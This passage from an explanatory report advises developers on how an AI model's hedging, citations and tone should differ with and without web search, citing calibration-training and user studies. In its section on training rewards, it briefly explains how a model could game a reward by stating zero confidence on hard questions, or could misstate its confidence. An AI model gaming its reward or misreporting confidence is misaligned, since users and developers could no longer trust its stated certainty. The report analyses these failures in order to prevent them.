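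A link or a phrase such as "according to the library's website" shows readers where a claim came from, even if they never click. A closing time from the library's page deserves more trust than one the model produced from training data, so hiding the difference would withhold useful information. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission when a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change a user's understanding.

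This argument assumes that the page supports the claim. A 2023 audit of four generative search engines, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the statements. The audit is old, but later ones have also found systems whose citations often fail to support their claims. A link to a page that gives a different closing time is worse than no link, because it misinforms the reader about where the claim came from. The argument for showing sources is therefore also a reason to check that a page supports the claim before linking to it.

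Hedging equally in both modes would mislead readers when search has settled the question. "I think the library closes at six" suggests a doubt that the library's website may have removed. But developers usually don't know which questions a search has settled. If answers about recent facts are right 90 percent of the time, one in ten is still wrong, perhaps because the model found last year's opening hours. False assurance usually does more harm than needless doubt, which is a reason to keep all the hedges, but doing so is too cautious for simple lookups. By the formula above, hedging at 90 percent accuracy is worthwhile only if the harm a hedge prevents when the answer is wrong is more than nine times the harm it does when the answer is right. That is plausible for drug doses but not for library hours.

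The reasons for doubt also differ between the modes. OpenAI's suggested phrases for expressing uncertainty include "If my information is up to date", which an answer written without search might need, and "If my sources are correct", which an answer written with search might need. Both can express the same amount of doubt, so keeping calibration constant can require different words even when search hasn't changed the accuracy.

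People may also expect something different from search. Someone who turns it on to compare train times probably wants a short answer with a date and a source. But when the model decides whether to search, the user hasn't asked for a different kind of answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on most of the prompts that Amani and colleagues gave it, and probably not all of those users expected something like a reference work. A worried parent who asks about a child's fever wants the same kindness whether or not the model looks anything up. Users' expectations are therefore a reason to fit the register to the request, but they justify a separate register for search only when the user has chosen to search.

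### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that context alone can change a model's default tone or style. The defaults of truthfulness and objectivity can change only if someone explicitly asks, and they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

Two parts of the Spec apply to how confident an answer sounds. Expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so context can change it. But the rule against lying has a stronger status, and it requires the model to be forthright about its confidence. The most natural reading is that an answer with search may sound more formal than one without it, but not more certain than the evidence justifies.

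The Spec has separate presentation rules for some modes. In voice conversations, the model shouldn't change the way it speaks unless the user asks. When a program will process the output, the model should produce exactly the requested format, without clarifying questions or added remarks. The sections on uncertainty, style and voice have no separate rule for search. Whether or not the model has searched, OpenAI wants formatting that helps people scan an answer, and shorter, more conversational answers to simple factual questions.

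OpenAI comes closest to addressing search in its examples. In one, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer, written after a web search, gives a date, names its sources, and describes the figure as an estimate. The rejected answer draws on training data and states the 2022 census figure without qualification. OpenAI's preferred search answer is therefore more qualified than the answer from training data, whereas GPT-4o-mini used fewer hedges per word with search on.

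The approved answer also has problems. It gives the population as "approximately 6,972,807", although OpenAI recommends round numbers for uncertain quantities. That figure is about 860,000 higher than the census figure, far more than a few years of population growth could plausibly explain. A well-calibrated answer would mention that the two sources apparently disagree.

Another pair of examples concerns MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may have memorized it. OpenAI accepts an unhedged answer from memory and treats adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. The model hasn't memorized the hash of "gremlin", so OpenAI wants it to say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A model without tools should therefore hedge only when it is likely to be wrong, which amounts to constant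 calibration.

These examples come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The latest, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. OpenAI's summaries of the two revisions don't mention a presentation rule for search. Such a rule might also belong outside the Spec, because the Spec covers the model's behavior and not the whole product, which includes source panels and "Searching the web" messages.

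OpenAI's March 2026 update to one of its models shows how easily these issues get mixed up. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would give more accurate answers and better-contextualized results when it searched the web, with fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". Fewer caveats would make answers sound surer, but less declarative phrasing would make them sound less sure, so the overall effect could be in either direction. OpenAI presented both style changes as improvements to the flow of conversation. If search answers did sound surer after the update, users could not tell whether better search results or the new style was responsible.

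Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Anthropic lets Claude adapt its tone and style to the setting but wants its underlying values and personality to stay constant, like those of an actor playing different parts. It also wants Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. Under the constitution, Claude has to judge how reliable search results are, but the document doesn't appear to prescribe a separate style for answers that use them.

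### Four policies

A developer could adopt one of at least four policies. Under *identical presentation*, answers have the same wording and layout in both modes and never include links. *Constant tone with citations added* keeps the hedging and layout the same but shows links for claims that come from web pages. With *assurance set by measured accuracy*, the model hedges according to how often it is right on that kind of question in that mode. Under *user choice*, users pick the style they prefer. The table compares the policies on a factual lookup, a contested question and a text-editing request.

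| Policy | "What time does the library close today?" | "Do school phone bans improve grades?" | "Shorten this cover letter." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical presentation | Gives a time that the user can't easily check | Hides the studies behind the answer | Works well |
| Constant tone with citations added | Links to the library's page, but may keep a needless "I think" | Links to the studies without sounding surer | Works well, with no links to show |
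| Assurance set by measured accuracy | Drops the hedge if such answers are usually right | Has no agreed answer to measure against | Has almost nothing to adjust |
| User choice | Lets the user pick a brief or chatty reply | Could let the user switch off justified doubt | Should affect only remarks around the letter |

Identical presentation is clearly right only for editing requests. OpenAI tells its models not to change anything the user didn't ask them to change, so a cover letter shouldn't gain headings, links or a more formal tone just because a search tool is available. For the other two requests, identical presentation removes the cue that helped people most in the Theta experiment. It can also break the rules of providers that require visible citations.

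For a developer who hasn't measured accuracy, the best starting point is to keep the model's tone the same with and without search, and add citations when it searches. The citations show where claims came from, and the constant tone keeps the model from sounding surer just because it searched. Search may still raise users' trust more than it should, because links alone may make an answer more appealing. Some lookups will also have more hedges than they need, but this is a minor problem unless users see so many hedges that they start to ignore them.

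Setting assurance by measured accuracy would remove those needless hedges. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, show that training can do much of the work, at least for confidence stated as a number. They trained a model on factual questions with a reward that depended on its stated confidence *p*. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is

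*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²,

which is highest when *p* = *q*. With a 60 percent chance of being right, for example, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.9 earns only 0.27. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.

After training, the model's expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy hardly changed (34.5 percent before, 35.8 percent after). The share of its errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 88.6 to 3.9 percent. So a developer doesn't have to accept overconfidence to get accurate answers. But by default OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in ordinary words instead of percentages, so a product would still have to turn a confidence score of 0.6 into a phrase that readers understand as about 60 percent. Calibration learned in one mode, with or without search, also might not carry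 over to the other.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to mark where its reasoning seemed unreliable, so that the system could retrieve text there. With help from a small classifier, the trained system retrieved text for 88.2 percent of the questions it would have gotten wrong, up from 15.1 percent before training. A product that worked this way would search mostly on its hardest questions. Its search answers could then be wrong more often than its answers without search, even if searching helped every time. In that case, sounding more confident after a search would mean sounding more confident when the answer was more likely to be wrong.

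Measured accuracy is less useful for contested questions, because a developer can't score "phone bans improve grades" against an answer key. The developer can still score smaller claims, such as what a particular study found and how many schools took part. The model could state those plainly and hedge only the overall conclusion. The hedges should be specific. In an example about why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI approves an answer that reports what is known and notes that neither company has confirmed it. It rejects answers that state the reason as fact or just call the matter speculation.

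Letting users choose works for a model's tone, but not for how confident it sounds. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT already lets people choose a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. It does no harm if one person likes friendly answers and another likes terse ones. But users can't see how often the model is wrong, so they can't tell how much confidence to ask for. A developer could let users choose everything about the manner except how much doubt an answer expresses, but it would still need one of the other policies as a default for people who never open the settings.

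For most products, it would be sensible to start with the same tone with and without search, and to add citations that the developer has checked. The developer can then remove hedges from each kind of lookup whose measured accuracy passes the threshold. Answers to contested questions should keep a hedge on the overall conclusion, however many pages the model has read, unless those pages settle the matter.

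## Writing a presentation policy and checking that it works

A presentation policy has to be written as specific rules before writers, engineers and models can follow it. "Sound equally sure in both modes" is too vague, because two people could read the same answer and disagree about whether it complies.

### Rules that someone can check

In these example rules, the numbers are only illustrations.

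| Part of the answer | Rule in both modes | What changes after a search |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Use full sentences and match the formality of the request | Nothing |
| Length | Put the answer in the opening sentence, and stop within 60 words on a simple lookup | Nothing, unless the pages add something the user needs |
| Hedging | Hedge a claim if answers of that kind are right less than 80 percent of the time | The developer uses the accuracy measured with search |
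| Citations | Never give a reference from memory as if the model had just read it | Each claim taken from a page gets a link to it |

Until the developer has measured accuracy with search, the policy should keep using the accuracy figure measured without it, so that searching alone never removes a hedge. The length rule also affects how sure an answer sounds, because extra background makes the hedges less noticeable.

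To link claims correctly, the product needs a record of where each one came from. The model can write its answer as a list of claims and attach either a passage from a page or the label "memory" to each. Suppose it writes that a library closes at six today and is quietest before noon. If the closing time came from the library's website and the quiet hours came from training, only the closing time should get a link. The model can also attach a page to a claim from training, so the labels need checking before the user sees them.

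If the passage doesn't support the claim, the product can search again, or relabel the claim as coming from memory and apply the closed-book hedging rule. Deleting only the link would leave an unsupported claim worded as confidently as before.

An automatic check will make mistakes too. Imagine that 80 of 100 links support their claims, and that the checker passes 90 percent of the good links and 30 percent of the bad ones. Users would see 72 good links and 6 bad ones, so 92 percent of the links they see would be good instead of 80 percent. The checker would also remove 8 good links. The developer needs a hand-labeled sample to measure the real rates.

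Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, tested one check before Llama-3-8B writes and another afterward. The first check discards passages with low retrieval scores. They used a method called conformal prediction to set the cutoff, using questions with known sources, so that about 90 percent of correct passages should pass. This doesn't mean that 90 percent of the passages that pass are correct, although one of their equations is written that way. If 20 of 100 passages were correct, the filter could keep 18 of those along with 40 incorrect ones.

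Filtering raised the share of answers consistent with the reference from 53.0 to 59.5 percent on one set of expert questions. On two sets of financial questions, it lowered the share from 59.7 to 49.5 percent and from 65.3 to 49.7 percent, because the search often failed to find the right passage. Geissler and colleagues suggest using the share of questions with at least one passage above the cutoff as a warning sign. It should be around 90 percent, but it was only 76 and 61 percent for the financial questions.

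The check after writing is based on how much attention the model gave each passage as it wrote. Geissler and colleagues report that it detects inconsistent answers "with a chance of up to 77%". This is probably a ranking score, not the share of inconsistent answers caught, because they evaluate the check by how well it ranks consistent answers above inconsistent ones. The check needs the model's internal attention values, which developers who use a commercial model usually can't get. They would have to use another model to compare each claim with its passage.

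When a search finds nothing useful, the model should say so and then give whatever it knows, labeled as memory. For example, it could reply, "I couldn't find today's hours. The library normally closes at six, but I haven't confirmed that." A rule that allows only claims found in the search results would be too strict, as the needless abstentions in *In RAG We Trust?* showed.

### Where to apply the rules

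| Place | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Minutes to edit, plus some extra text in every request | Changes traits that nobody meant to change |
| Rewriting step | Another model call and a longer wait for every answer | Drops a caveat or alters a fact |
| Training | Weeks of work, scored examples and access to the model's weights | Lowers accuracy, or works in only one mode |
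| Interface | Design work, and users' time and attention | People don't look at it |

A rewriting step gives the developer close control over tone, and comparing the claims before and after can catch altered facts. But the rewriting model can't start until the draft is finished, so users wait longer for the first word. The system prompt is the easiest place to begin, so developers may be tempted not to test it.

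Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, show that prompting for one trait can change others, which is why prompts need testing. They told eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to show one of 13 traits, such as "friendly", "professional" or "expert". Another model compared each answer with one of similar length written without the instruction, and chose which showed more of each trait. If an instruction didn't affect a trait, the styled answer would be chosen about 50 percent of the time. For traits the instruction didn't mention, the rate differed from 50 percent by an average of 16.6 percentage points.

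In everyday conversation, asking for "friendly" answers made them less professional in six of the eight models. When told to be friendly, Llama-3.1-8B won on professionalism only 37.6 percent of the time. Adding "be professional" to search mode could make answers less friendly, since that instruction reduced Qwen3.5-9B's win rate on friendliness to 40 percent in task requests. In everyday conversation, asking for "helpful" answers also made them more outgoing, but asking for "outgoing" answers made them less helpful.

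Asking for both traits, as in "Please be friendly but professional", moved the unintended trait 28.5 points in the desired direction on average but weakened the requested one by 13.5 points. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers moved the unintended trait about as far (29.8 points) but weakened the requested one about twice as much (26.9 points). The training figures leave out the two commercial models, so the comparison isn't exact.

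The 13 traits didn't include certainty, so it is still unknown how much "be professional" changes hedging. A model did all the judging, and people might not notice the same differences. A sensible precaution is to replace adjectives with instructions about specific behavior, such as "don't remove a hedge just because you searched". The developer should still measure the other traits before and after the edit, because Cho and colleagues didn't test whether specific instructions have fewer side effects.

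### Training a model to state its confidence

Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study found higher confidence in wrong answers with search, also tried to correct it through training. Their model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. The Brier-based reward is

*R* = *y* − λ(*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much calibration counts. The alternative they designed, the margin-separated reward, is

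1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *q*)²] for a right answer, and −β₂*q*² for a wrong one.

The table uses β₁ = β₂ = 1, chosen here for illustration.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Brier-based, λ = 1 | Brier-based, λ = 1/3 | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.99 | 0.997 | 1.99 |
| Right | 30% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| Wrong | 30% | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.81 | −0.27 | −0.81 |

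All three rewards favor high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. With λ = 1, however, an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. A model that states its true chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so raising that chance from 10 to 20 percent on a hard question adds only 0.03 to its average reward. With λ = 1/3, the same improvement adds 0.077. Under λ = 1, a model can therefore do fairly well by giving up on hard questions and stating zero confidence. The margin-separated reward discourages this because every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0.

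When β₁ and β₂ are equal, the margin-separated reward is a rescaled Brier-based reward with a smaller λ. The last column of the table is exactly twice what λ = 1/2 would give. When β₁ and β₂ differ, the model maximizes its expected reward by misstating its confidence. For example, if β₂ were twice β₁, a model with a 60 percent chance of being right would do best by stating 43 percent. A developer who wants calibrated confidence should therefore keep β₁ and β₂ equal.

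Xuan and colleagues trained three small models to search a copy of Wikipedia. They tested the models on Natural Questions, which was part of the training mix, and on SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions that wasn't. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy, Natural Questions (%) | ECE | Accuracy, SimpleQA-verified (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
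| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy only | 43.1 | 0.528 | 34.8 | 0.610 |
| | Brier-based, λ = 1 | 22.3 | 0.091 | 21.2 | 0.027 |
| | Margin-separated | 45.5 | 0.303 | 36.6 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy only | 61.1 | 0.363 | 40.7 | 0.441 |
| | Brier-based, λ = 1 | 65.2 | 0.221 | 24.4 | 0.050 |
| | Margin-separated | 69.3 | 0.238 | 40.9 | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy only | 45.7 | 0.452 | 42.2 | 0.287 |
| | Brier-based, λ = 1 | 28.5 | 0.115 | 33.1 | 0.036 |
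| | Margin-separated | 45.5 | 0.272 | 41.8 | 0.106 |

With λ = 1, calibration error fell the most, but accuracy dropped sharply in five of the six comparisons. The margin-separated reward cut calibration error by at least a third and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Setting λ to 1/3 worked almost as well, with accuracy 0.4 to 1.7 points lower than with the margin-separated reward and calibration error up to 0.04 higher. When the models searched the live web instead, accuracy stayed within a point of what training for accuracy alone achieved.

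The reward that Guo and colleagues used is the λ = 1 version written differently, yet their model kept its accuracy. They compared the trained model with the same model before training, while Xuan and colleagues used a harder standard, a model trained purely for accuracy. The two studies also used different models and tasks. A developer who tries this reward should watch accuracy throughout training.

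Even the better results leave a lot of miscalibration. For Qwen2.5-3B with the margin-separated reward, the calibration error and the Brier score on Natural Questions are both 0.303. The two measures are also nearly identical in most of the other results for this reward, which suggests that the models mostly stated confidences near 0 or 100 percent. Such confidences are enough to decide whether to hedge, but not to choose between "probably" and "almost certainly". The tests covered only small models and questions with short answers.

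Developers should try adjusting a model's stated confidence before they retrain it. Xuan and colleagues tested one such adjustment, which barely helped (0.528 to 0.500 for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions). But they used a fixed setting instead of fitting it to the model's past errors, so their test probably understates how much this kind of adjustment can help.

Training can also teach a model when to hedge in words. Guo and colleagues trained a model to mark unreliable reasoning. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Under this reward, leaving out the marker gives a higher score on average only if the answer has more than a 57 percent chance of being right. A developer who wanted an 80 percent threshold could change the score for an unmarked wrong answer from −2 to −6.

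Deep research reports contain many claims, so one confidence score for the whole report isn't much use. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, split a topic into smaller questions and have a search model update its confidence as it reads. On a benchmark of difficult searches, their system's normalized calibration error was 0.34, slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36 and GPT-4o's 0.39, though all three are poor. The system's reports scored 34.1 for overall quality, compared with 48.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode.

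An example in their appendix shows how such a score can mislead. The model searched for an investor's principles and gave a confidence of 3. It then opened a result and raised its confidence to 8, although the text was word for word the summary it had already seen in the search results. Yuan and colleagues state in their abstract that the method "significantly increases user trust", but the experiments they describe didn't involve users. Before showing these scores, a developer should test whether seeing them leads people to reject more of the wrong claims.

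### Putting the evidence where people will see it

Users may rarely check references, even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a July 2025 study in which 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates, at only about 22 percent and 12 percent. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a supporting passage should appear beside the claim, or at least on hover.

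What appears there also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 70 percent of the details were right. People saw the full article, three passages from it, or another AI's explanation of the answer.

| Support shown | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
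|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and overall acceptance, assuming exactly 70 percent of the answers were right.)

People checked answers fastest with explanations, but they accepted three times as many wrong answers as they did with passages. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d'*) was similar with all three kinds of support, between about 1.8 and 2.0, so the kind of support mostly changed how willing they were to agree. Passages made people more skeptical, so they also rejected more right answers. For answers that summarized several parts of an article, people were most accurate with the full text, though its lead over passages wasn't statistically significant. Irons and colleagues excluded data from people who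 had hardly opened the support, so these rates apply to users who do open it.

More precise links can help people find an error inside a long text. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) linked each phrase of an AI-written medical summary to the matching passage in the patient's record. In each condition, 20 people answered two questions about details that the summary had gotten wrong. Correct answers rose from about 5 of 40 (12.5 percent) without the links to 28 of 40 (70 percent) with them. The questions were deliberately tricky, and everyone had the record in front of them, which is unusual for a web search. Of the 159 links, 12 were incorrect and another 18 were slightly off in meaning.

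*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces citations that readers can expand in steps. Clicking a sentence splits it into separate claims, and each claim opens into excerpts that support or contradict it. Fifteen students, mostly doctoral or medical, spent ten minutes reviewing a claim and then rewrote it from memory. An outside grader gave their rewrites an average of 4.0 for faithfulness to the evidence, compared with 2.9 when they had used a tool for questioning the papers. The design suits deep research reports, because their conclusions often go further than their sources. It is less suited to simple lookups, such as a library's closing time, because few people would spend ten minutes checking the answer.

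Too much detail can also hinder users. The researchers who tested *PaperTrail* appreciated its claim-by-claim evidence but found it cluttered the screen. They also kept relying on the model's text, partly to avoid a tiring editing task.

Color can warn users without requiring a click. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), people chose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some used an "AI-generated search tool", which was really GPT-3.5 answering from its training. On a question that it tended to get wrong, 47 percent of its users chose correctly, compared with 93 percent of those using an ordinary search engine. Both groups rated their tool about equally reliable.

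A follow-up with 120 people used the older GPT-3 and colored the measurements it gave by how likely the model had been to write them. On the hard question, 26 percent of people chose correctly with plain text, 53 percent when unlikely numbers were shown in red, and 58 percent when likely numbers were also shown in green. The colors helped mainly by getting people to ask again. Among people who began the hard task by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

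But the conditions were ideal for the warning. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the hard question, so the errors tended to come with low confidence, and asking again usually produced the right answer. Neither is guaranteed in a product. Highlighting can also lower trust, as it did in Li and Aral's experiment, so a developer should add colors only after checking that red claims are wrong much more often than green ones.

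### A check before each release

The developer needs to run a fixed set of questions with search on and with search off before every release. The set could contain 400 questions, covering old facts, recent facts, contested topics, editing requests and questions that a search can't answer. The developer should run each question five times in each mode and log whether the model searched. The answer key for recent facts needs to be up to date.

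If a model gets a question right in all five runs, both with search on and with it off, a difference in how sure it sounds is hard to justify. The comparison of tone should therefore use only questions on which the number of right answers differs by at most one between the two modes. Suppose 200 questions meet this condition, and the difference in the share of hedged claims has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions. The average difference would then have a margin of error of about 2.8 points. To be confident that the true difference is under 5 points, the developer would need to measure an average difference below about 2.2 points. A test with too few questions would almost always find no significant difference, so that result alone isn't a safe basis for passing.

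The limits below are illustrative. A medical product should set stricter ones.

| What to check | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| Share of hedged claims, at equal accuracy | Whole 95% confidence interval within 5 points of zero |
| Assurance rated from 1 to 5 with links removed, at equal accuracy | Whole interval within 0.2 of zero |
| Wrong answers to lookups with no hedge on the main claim | At most 5% of lookups, and no more with search than without |
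| Displayed links that support their claim | At least 95% of 200 checked by hand |
| Failed searches that the answer mentions | At least 90% |
| Length on lookups | Median with search at most 1.25 times the closed-book median |
| Agreement with wrong answers in the user test | Rise of 10 points or more ruled out |

If search makes the model much more accurate on some kind of question, the limits for equal accuracy don't apply to those questions, but the limit on unhedged wrong answers still does.

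The user test should show the same facts in the closed-book manner and in the search manner, with half the answers wrong. If the two manners have the same effect, about 400 judgments of wrong answers for each would give an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 10-point rise in agreement. This would take 200 people, each judging four wrong answers and four right ones in a single manner. The estimate treats every judgment as independent, so a careful team would recruit somewhat more people. The test should also limit how far agreement with right answers can fall, because otherwise a product could pass by making people doubt everything.

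Developers should rerun the automatic checks after any change to the model, the system prompt, the search tool or the code that displays links. The user test costs more, so they can save it for changes that users would notice, such as a new citation format or a clear shift in hedging. They should also keep a second set of questions that nobody uses while editing prompts. Otherwise, after enough edits, the prompt may work better on the 400 test questions than on the questions other people ask.
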